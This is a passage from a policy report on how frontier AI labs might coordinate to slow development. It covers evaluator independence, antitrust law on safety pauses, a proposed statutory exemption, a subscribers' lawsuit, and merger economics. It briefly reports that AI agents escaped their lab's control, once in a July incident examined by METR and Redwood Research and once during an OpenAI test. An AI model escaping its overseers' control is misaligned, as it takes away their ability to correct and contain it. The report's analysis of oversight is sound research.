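Other critics doubted the motive. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic was expected to file within days to sell shares, and observers thought it might seek $100 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that the plan serves Anthropic at every step. In Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race and wanted the government to require its rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already used, and its leader was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf would rather regulators use the powers they already have, for example by holding AI companies liable for the harm their products do.

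A slowdown could also protect a leader's position. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have both made this point. Many American companies save money by using open models, and most of the best ones come from China. If an agreement led to restrictions on those models, the companies would have to buy from the leading American labs or do without.

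Several facts are hard to explain by self-interest alone. A company that warns its product might take over the internet risks putting off investors before a share sale, and AI shares fell after the essay. Altman was also considering a sale but postponed it, citing safety work. Musk had no lead to protect, although a company that is behind also gains if the leaders slow down. The investor Gavin Baker, who opposes putting a few people in control of AI, thought Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business. Baker could be right on both points, and the proposals could still be worth adopting.

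What a lab gives up is a better test of its motives than how sincere it seems. Sacks's dare set such a test, and Anthropic's measures in November partly met it. But Anthropic announced them after its share sale, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not expect six weeks to cost much. A slowdown that the leading labs would hate, such as a 5% limit on computing power for capability research, would show their motives more clearly, and it would protect them less if smaller companies were free to catch up.

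### Who chooses the referee

The most practical dispute is over embedded evaluators, because every other promise depends on someone who can check it. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks an evaluator the company invites would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

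Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside, he expects many of them to apply for the engineers' jobs. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from investors in the labs.

Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator, but Olson reports that sceptics in the industry cite its financial and personal ties with Anthropic as a reason competitors would not accept it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has there.

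These objections don't show that METR would hide a problem. Its report with Redwood Research on the July incident gave outsiders a detailed account of how a lab lost control of its agents. Evaluators with permanent access would also avoid having to test a model in a few days just before launch, and they would probably learn more than fully independent evaluators without that access, even if their own independence was imperfect. But evidence from car inspections and credit ratings suggests that lenient inspectors do well when the inspected party can choose its inspector, and a rival lab deciding whether to slow down also needs to trust the observer.

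Part of the difficulty would disappear if labs did not choose their own evaluators. Under the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, the government would appoint several assessors and send all of them to every company. It would average their estimates with the same weights for each company, so no lab could gain by finding a lenient assessor. Rival labs could set up something similar by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the evaluators. In September, some people with connections in Washington told Axios they were considering founding new evaluation groups. More groups would ease the staff shortage, but each company would still pick its own evaluators under the accord.

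## Does competition law let labs cooperate on safety?

US competition law, or antitrust law, leaves labs fairly free to share safety research, but agreeing to slow down is legally risky. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Both could be right, because the legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do.

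### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts normally judge agreements between competitors case by case under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, as illegal outright ("per se"), whatever the justification. Two AI labs couldn't, for example, set a minimum price in order to fund safety research, or agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

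An agreement to delay products looks like a limit on output because customers get less than they would under competition. If the labs agree to hold back their next models from January to June, subscribers pay the same price for older models until then. The labs may well gain from the delay, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma when both are careful. But a price-fixing cartel also raises its members' profits, so a judge can't tell from the gain alone whether the labs have avoided an accident or exploited their customers.

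Courts sometimes decline to apply the outright ban to a kind of agreement they have rarely seen, and a safety pause might qualify. Even then, they might reject the labs' safety argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that its members had to refuse competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court saw this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, expects judges to be just as unwilling to accept that competition in AI is too dangerous, although they might be more lenient where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. Antitrust law mainly protects customers, but much of the benefit of a slowdown would go to people who aren't customers of any lab.

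Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that pauses by itself, as OpenAI did in August 2026, doesn't violate it, and courts have held that companies may watch and follow their rivals. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause is less clearly legal. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but helping another project would require that project's consent, and the two would then have an agreement that removes a competitor. If the labs merged instead, merger review would apply.

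The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil cases under competition law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones, and state attorneys general and private customers can also sue. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their loss. If 20 million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a court found that an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less for six months, they would have lost $120 million and the labs would owe them $360 million. That is only about two days of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported for July 2026, but business customers could sue too, and the cases could last for years.

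### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI labs. The table applies the general rules to four possible ones.

| Agreement | Probable treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Case by case, and probably lawful | The reports reveal launch dates, prices or customers |
| A common test standard | Case by case, and probably lawful | Labs agree not to exceed the standard, or use it to shut out smaller rivals |
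| A joint minimum testing period | Uncertain | The period is longer than the tests need |
| A cap on training speed | Probably illegal outright | Little could, since the cap is itself a limit on output |

Sharing incident reports is the safest form of cooperation under competition law because each lab still decides for itself what to build and when. A report that a model escaped through a certain flaw helps rivals fix the same flaw. But if the lab adds that it has postponed its launch until March, rivals learn that they can delay too, so labs should remove such details or send the reports through a neutral body.

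A common standard restricts the labs a little more, although it also lets customers compare their models. Competition authorities generally accept standards for this reason, but they know that an industry can write one that only its largest members can afford to meet.

A minimum testing period directly delays products. If the labs agree on 30 days and one of them finishes its automated tests in 10, its customers wait another 20 days while no tests are running. A court would ask whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same safety. An agreement on which tests to complete, with no fixed number of days, would do so. This legally safer agreement is also better for safety because, as discussed earlier, days are a poor measure of testing.

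A cap on training speed limits how good the labs' future products can be, which is exactly what they compete on. How the labs set up such a limit affects the risk. Alaga and Schuett, whose work Felstead discusses, proposed that when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs should pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. They describe four versions:

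- **Voluntary.** Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so the risk is low.
- **By contract.** The labs promise each other to pause. This is the version most likely to be illegal outright.
- **Through a shared auditor.** Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them when to stop. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still halts another lab's product.
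- **By law.** A statute or regulation requires the pause. Labs that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute. A promise to stop, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties help to prove that the labs had an agreement. Labs that only need assurance about each other's conduct can get some of it lawfully by publishing what they do, but labs that also need to punish cheating would struggle to do so without a contract.

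### When carmakers cooperated on pollution

The best-known American case about rivals cooperating on a safety problem gives reason not to trust them too easily. In January 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that the companies had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing on devices that reduce air pollution.

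The arrangement had looked public-spirited. The carmakers did joint research on smog, and in 1955 they agreed to let each other use their pollution-control patents for free. But the department alleged that they had also agreed that none of them would announce or install a device before the others were ready. It listed three delays:

- In 1961 the companies had a device that feeds gases leaking from the engine back into it. They agreed not to install it outside California until the 1963 models, though they could have done so a year earlier.
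- In late 1962 and 1963 they agreed to hold back an improvement to that device.
- In early 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory for 1966 models. The carmakers found that they could install their own in time after all.

The department settled with the companies before trial, later in 1969, and they admitted nothing. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, ended the patent agreement and restricted the exchange of confidential technical information. It also required them to license the patents covered by the agreement to anyone for free. Cities and states objected, partly because a settlement gave them no court findings to use in their own lawsuits, but the Supreme Court let it stand in 1970.

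Because the case was settled, no court established that the carmakers had done what the government alleged, but the mechanism is still plausible. A company that must give its rivals every improvement for free has little to gain from inventing one. If no company moves first, the regulator also has no proof that a stricter rule can be met. The delay in California ended when outside suppliers provided that proof.

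Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly delayed the remedy, labs that agreed to slow AI development would be delaying the dangerous product. But their pact could easily hold back safety measures too. If labs agreed on a common set of safeguards and promised not to advertise anything better, they would save money and remove the pressure from customers and recruits that Amodei's race to the top depends on. An agreement that sets a minimum level of safety is therefore much easier to defend than one that sets a maximum.

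### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Unlike the American ban, it allows an exception even for serious restrictions. The companies must show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Labs could therefore try to justify an agreement to slow down, but they would struggle to meet the last condition if every leading lab took part.

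The EU has had a similar case against carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid.

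### Lawful routes

American labs that want to cooperate have four main ways to reduce their legal risk.

| Route | Could it cover a slowdown? | Protection against customers' lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency review letter | Only if the agency has no objection | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably not | Case-by-case review, and single instead of triple damages |
| Government-supervised agreement | Yes, if the government approves the plan | Covers actions taken under the plan |
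| Statutory exemption | Yes, under the 2026 proposals | Complete, if the labs can prove that they qualify |

A lab can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would reassure a lab's lawyers, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or customers.

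The agencies can also publish general guidance. Until December 2024 they had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for collaborations they would normally leave alone. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could replace it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the leading labs. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated, and in 2026 they began a joint inquiry into new ones. The FTC asked the public which technologies and business models most needed guidance.

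The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, protects joint research and standard-setting. Courts must judge such projects case by case, and companies that notify the agencies can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss. In the subscription example, the labs would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. Joint tests of models and shared methods for attacking them would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress amend the act to permit safety pauses if they respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and remain open to review.

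Government supervision offers stronger protection, but only under a statute. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a defence in court for what they do under them. Officials used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competitors coordinate medical supplies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing on the grounds that officials knew of it and had informally approved it. The president's signature on the labs' White House accord of September 2026 therefore doesn't by itself give them immunity.

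Some lawyers think these routes already give labs enough freedom. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of research and testing. But for a binding slowdown, only the last two routes offer real protection against private lawsuits, and both depend on the government.

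### The exemption in the defense bill

Members of Congress had drafted an exemption before Amodei asked for a waiver. In June 2026 Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, proposed adding one to the annual defense bill, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026). In July Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a nearly identical text, which appears in the Congressional Record for 13 July.

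The exemption has two parts. The first would let companies exchange information or help each other in order to reduce certain AI dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, theft by hostile states, and AI that improves itself dangerously. The second would let companies coordinate a delay or limit on training, testing or release, as long as they first tell the attorney general which danger they are addressing and what they plan to restrict. Latta's version also requires them to notify the FTC.

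All four agreements in the earlier table could qualify, even the cap on training speed. But in a lawsuit the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the exchange served any purpose other than safety. This could be difficult, because a slowdown also saves money on chips and may protect a lead.

The drafts are more permissive in other ways. Companies must give notice of a slowdown but don't need approval, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never see it. In both texts, the exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but neither repeats this limit for coordinated delays. Both drafts also cover limits on testing. Such limits can be justified, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, but labs could also try to use this provision to drop an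 expensive test together. They would have to convince a court that dropping the test reduced the danger. Under Latta's version, the attorney general or the FTC could ask a court to stop companies that acted in bad faith.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the bill. By then the idea had powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate in this way, according to Huamani. On 15 September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson does not oppose all guidance for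 collaborating competitors, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024.

The two requests are compatible, because an exemption could apply until a safety law took effect. But Ferguson's doubt has some basis, since a lab that already had an exemption would have less reason to push for the law.

The Trump administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that the labs had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than the waiver for conversations described in Amodei's essay. Critics of big technology companies were also hostile, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

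The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the defense bill as of 3 December. The bill was unfinished, so no exemption had become law through it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the lab leaders endorsed a slower pace, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California, according to Huamani's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (TechSpot, 2026). They want to represent all paid subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly in their public exchange on 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They trace the alleged coordination to the employees' petition in July.

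The plaintiffs don't object if a lab slows down by itself, or if labs ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs thus agree that AI is dangerous but don't think the labs should decide together what to do about it.

The plaintiffs' case has at least two weaknesses. First, they must prove an agreement, but none of the leaders named a speed or a date, and a court may regard their posts as separate opinions. The July petition is weak evidence because it asked for government support, and American law generally protects joint appeals to the government. Second, they must prove harm. OpenAI released two more models later in September, which is hard to reconcile with a pact to slow down, and it said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its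 own test results.

But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and private messages between the companies could reveal one if the court orders them to hand over documents. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

Even a weak case can affect how labs behave. A company's lawyers may now advise its chief executive not to reply when a rival publicly proposes a safety measure. The FTC has also accused companies of unlawfully inviting rivals to collude even when no rival accepted. Labs that stop making public proposals and replies will find it harder to learn whether the others are willing to be careful.

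### Is existing law enough?

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, which asked antitrust experts whether labs need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The experts are anonymous and the Chamber chose them, so their answers are better evidence of the range of professional opinion than of how common each view is.

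Those who think existing law is enough argue that courts can already tell real safety work from a cartel. One expert suggested a standards body could handle safety concerns within current law. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because developers had shown they wouldn't protect the public on their own. The labs' record gives some support to the view that existing law is enough, since they have already exchanged warnings, tested each other's released models and announced their cryptography findings together, all without an exemption from competition law.

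Others want guidance because fear of the law may prevent useful projects from starting. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the agencies that the harm is mainly in collaborations that never happen. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety. There is little evidence that fear of the law has stopped such work. The Center relies on Felstead's suggestion that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in 2025 because of antitrust concerns. But the companies also had an obvious commercial reason, since neither would want to show its rival an unreleased model. Still, guidance is easy to issue and easier to correct than a statute. One expert feared that a statutory exemption would soon be out of date, and another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

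The argument for an exemption is strongest for agreements to limit the speed of development. Guidance can't stop a customer from suing, and the labs' lawyers can't promise that a court will listen to arguments about safety. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with strict conditions and opposes a general exemption for AI labs. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger.

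A legal requirement would also do more to limit the race than an exemption would. An exemption might let the labs write a contract with penalties for cheating, but the contract would bind only the labs that signed it. A lab that preferred to race could refuse to sign and take the others' customers. A legal requirement would bind that lab too, at least within the country that passed it.

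## When would one lab merge with another?

Two labs that agreed to slow down could be breaking competition law, but if they merged, the new company could go as slowly as it liked, because the law on agreements between competitors doesn't cover decisions made within one company. Even so, the leading AI labs have shown little interest in merging. One reason may be that a merger often helps the firms outside it more than the firms that merge. AI companies that have combined mostly did so to get money, staff or computing power, and they rarely mentioned safety.

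### Two calculations with three firms

Economists often model a market in which firms choose how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. Suppose three equal firms sell the same product. Let *a* be the price at which nobody would buy it and *c* the cost of supplying one unit, and let the price fall by one for each extra unit sold. If *n* firms each choose the best quantity given what the others sell, each earns

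(*a* − *c*)² / (*n* + 1)².

With (*a* − *c*)² as the unit of profit, each of the three firms earns 1/16, so two of them together earn 1/8. If those two merge, only two firms remain and the merged one earns 1/9, so the partners do better by staying apart. The merged firm sells less than the partners did in order to raise the price, but the third firm responds by selling more.

The answer changes if the firms compete for a single prize and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With *n* firms, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize and expects a profit of 1/*n*² of it. If two of the three firms merge, their combined expected profit rises from 2/9 of the prize to 1/4. They gain because they no longer bid against each other, which cuts their combined spending from 4/9 of the prize to 1/4.

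| | Market for a product (in units of profit) | Contest for one prize (as a share of the prize) |
|---|---|---|
| Two partners before merging | 0.125 | 0.222 |
| The same two after merging | 0.111 | 0.250 |
| Change for each partner | −0.007 | +0.014 |
| Change for the firm left out | +0.049 | +0.139 |

In both cases the firm left out gains the most. In the contest it gains ten times as much as each partner, so each firm would rather wait for the other two to merge. If a merger also made a disaster less likely, the firm left out would share that benefit without giving up anything, which is another reason to wait.

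The contest result depends on the number of firms. With four equal firms, two partners would together expect 2/16 of the prize before merging and 1/9 after, so they would not merge. Three of the four would gain by merging, going from 3/16 to 1/4, but all three owners would have to agree.

If spending roughly measures how hard the firms race, a merger slows the industry as a whole. In the three-firm contest, total spending falls from 67% of the prize to 50%, although the remaining rival raises its own spending slightly, from 22% to 25%.

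Real labs differ from both models. They must pay to develop their products, and a merged lab needs one frontier training run instead of two. In the first market, merging would be profitable if a run cost more than 22% of what each lab earned before paying for it. Labs also set prices for slightly different products, and mergers in such markets are usually profitable because the firm left out tends to raise its price too. It is safer to conclude that outsiders often gain the most from a merger, and that concern about a shared danger doesn't remove the temptation to let others merge.

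Sharing the prize can have some of the same effect as a merger. Suppose the three contestants agree to divide half the prize equally and compete for the rest. Each then expects 2/9 of the prize, twice as much as before, and total spending halves. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied works similarly, although the money goes to good causes. They suggest it take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up part of its winnings while a rival keeps everything. Labs that paid each other directly would have a legal problem, because in 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had pooled their profits.

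### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter goes further than sharing a prize, because OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it instead. The clause applies to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

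OpenAI named no outside judge, so it would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified. It could easily decide that none does, because the Charter contains no test of whether a project is value-aligned, and nobody can verify a two-year forecast in advance. OpenAI would also have to accept that it was behind. Suppose it gives a rival a 60% chance of success within two years and itself a 65% chance. The rival meets the numerical threshold, but OpenAI can still say that it expects to succeed first. The clause is therefore least likely to apply when two labs are close, which is when most race models predict the worst corner-cutting.

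OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify what "assisting" another project would involve. OpenAI could lend the project its chips, send it researchers or sell it the whole company, and only the sale would be a merger.

The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation under the control of the original nonprofit. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter. One of Delaware's conditions goes further, requiring the company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

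Critics of the restructuring considered this an important concession but a weak guarantee. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't. The attorneys general might still have some leverage. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The stop-and-assist clause appears in the Charter under the heading "Long-term safety", so a state could argue that the directors must take it seriously even if it would cost investors a lot of money. But a court would struggle to order OpenAI to assist a rival on terms that the two had never agreed on.

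OpenAI's nonprofit also has a financial reason not to let the company stop competing. It received a 26% stake in the new company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant encourages the nonprofit to favour speed. The warrant would probably become worthless if OpenAI stopped competing.

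In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI, none of which includes a promise to stop competing. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That sounds more like a joint pause than OpenAI giving way to a rival. Altman neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it, so the promise probably still stands, but OpenAI's leaders no longer present it as part of their plan.

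### Two attempts that failed

OpenAI and Anthropic once discussed a merger. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive because it no longer trusted him to be candid with it. Within days, the board approached Amodei about merging the two companies as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. The idea "didn't get very far".

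The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, provided more detail two years later. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was its chief scientist and a member of the board when it dismissed Altman. He testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the deal, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The deal might have put Amodei in charge of the company that he and his sister Daniela had left in 2020.

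Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles" for the collapse of the talks. Marketing AI Institute thinks these probably involved the labs' complicated agreements with investors. That is plausible, because Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, while Google and Amazon, two of Microsoft's main competitors, had invested in Anthropic. Sutskever also testified that other directors were much more supportive of a merger than he was, and that Helen Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed this.

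OpenAI's staff would have been another obstacle. Almost all of them threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board brought him back, which it did within five days. If they had left, a merger would have given Anthropic computing contracts and a famous product but few of the people who built it.

The board seems to have wanted a new chief executive more than an end to the race, so safety was not clearly the reason for the proposed merger. The talks also failed almost at once, even though conditions were unusually favourable. One lab was in crisis, its board was willing to hand control to the other lab's leader, and many people at the two companies had worked together.

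In February 2025, a group led by Musk, which included his own lab, xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Musk said he wanted to make OpenAI open-source and "safety-focused" again. OpenAI's board rejected the bid unanimously, and Altman suggested that Musk was just trying to slow a competitor down.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that Musk had pushed in OpenAI's early days for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman also said Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Musk described himself at the trial as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Both men say they want safe AI, which suggests that shared aims aren't enough for a merger if neither side trusts the other to pursue them.

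### Why AI companies have combined

The best-known combinations in the industry had other purposes.

| Companies | What happened | Main motive stated or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | Google joined two research groups that it already owned | Faster progress, with safer development as a second aim |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI, 2024 | Microsoft hired most of the start-up's staff and paid to use its models | Experienced people for consumer products |
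| SpaceX and xAI, February 2026 | Musk's rocket company bought his AI lab | Data centres in space, and money for xAI |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha, April 2026 | A Canadian and a German AI company announced a merger | An alternative to foreign suppliers |

Google's reorganization comes closest to a safety merger. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised that the new unit would speed up the company's progress and help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". But Google already owned both groups, so combining them ended some internal duplication without changing the race between companies.

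When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk emphasized computing power. He argued that the Earth can't supply enough electricity for AI and that satellites could run on almost constant sunlight (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Investors saw a more immediate reason. xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned, and one of its investors said Musk "couldn't leave xAI alone" against stronger competitors, according to Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026). The purchase probably kept xAI competing when it might otherwise have run out of money.

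Governments took an interest in the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha, which removes one small competitor to create a stronger one. The two companies want to offer "sovereign" AI, which customers can run under their own country's laws without depending on a foreign supplier. The German retail group behind the supermarket chain Lidl intends to invest €500 million, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). A German and a Canadian minister attended the announcement. Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company, so The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* describes the deal as an acquisition that both governments needed to call a merger. Fortune (2026) places the merger within a wider effort by countries such as Canada, France and Japan to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI.

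The merger talks reported in October 2026 would not have joined two leading labs either. Nvidia was reportedly in early talks to buy Reflection AI, hire its staff or invest more in it (Riley, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*). Tesla and SpaceX set up committees of independent directors to discuss a merger (Parekh, 2026, *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI. Musk, Nvidia, OpenAI & AI Agents*). Musk called the merger "a good idea", but he has a stake in both companies and must stay out of the talks.

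Acquisitions can also end existing cooperation. SpaceX bought the coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. The two companies are unlikely to become partners if OpenAI doesn't trust SpaceX as a customer.

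Rivals more often cooperate by selling each other computing power or access to customers. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering its models through Google's cloud service, where Anthropic's were already available. Anthropic also trains models on Google's chips, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Such ties give a company some reason to want its rival to do well, but the effect on safety is probably small. In Armstrong's race model, if a runner-up that cared only about its own success acquired a tenth of the leader, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.9. A company leading by 0.2 could then raise its safety level only from 0.2 to 0.22.

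### What would make a merger more likely

A lab is most likely to accept a merger if it is short of money or too far behind to win. xAI was in this position before SpaceX bought it. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the opposite position, since both raised large sums in late 2026 at valuations above $1 trillion, but their commitments to suppliers could quickly leave them short of money if revenue fell. Even then, a distressed lab would probably sell to a company with plenty of chips and cash, such as Google or Microsoft, rather than to another lab with similar costs.

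The two labs would also have to get along. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. Many of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leaders, and they would want to know who would have the final say in a merged lab.

Deciding who would control a merged company is unusually hard for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's. At most one of these bodies could control a merged board. Each exists to protect a mission from commercial pressure, so before giving up their power, its members would need to be convinced that the other body would protect the mission as well as they had. OpenAI's nonprofit must approve any sale or change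 of control in writing, and must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents. The attorney general can hire experts to study the deal at the nonprofit's expense.

The US government could overcome some of this reluctance. It buys AI systems for the armed forces, controls chip exports and can offer contracts or legal protection to a combined company. But so far it has preferred to let several labs compete and regulate themselves.

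Competition regulators may be the largest obstacle. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must report large ones in advance and normally wait 30 days. Regulators start with an index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, they presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. If two of three equal firms merged, the index would rise from 3,333 to 5,556. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, they would have almost all the revenue of the firms that only develop models. They would have to persuade a court that the relevant market also includes Google and other large technology companies, and even then their combined share might be too high.

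Courts probably wouldn't allow the merger on safety grounds. In 1963 the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Philadelphia banks and held that wider social or economic benefits can't justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. Courts make an exception for a company that is about to fail and can't find a buyer that would harm competition less. A struggling lab might qualify, but the leading labs wouldn't. Even if federal regulators didn't sue, states and private parties could.

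Companies can try to avoid merger review by hiring a rival's staff instead of buying the rival, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the deal counted as a merger but cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection was not a strong competitor. That reasoning would not apply if one leading lab hired most of another's researchers.

### Would one lab be safer than two?

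The main benefit for safety would be a weaker race. Gan's model, described earlier, puts the probability of catastrophe at 53% with two labs and 75% with three. A merged lab might also have a longer lead over everyone else, and so less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues mention research suggesting that races without a finishing line tend to produce one dominant leader.

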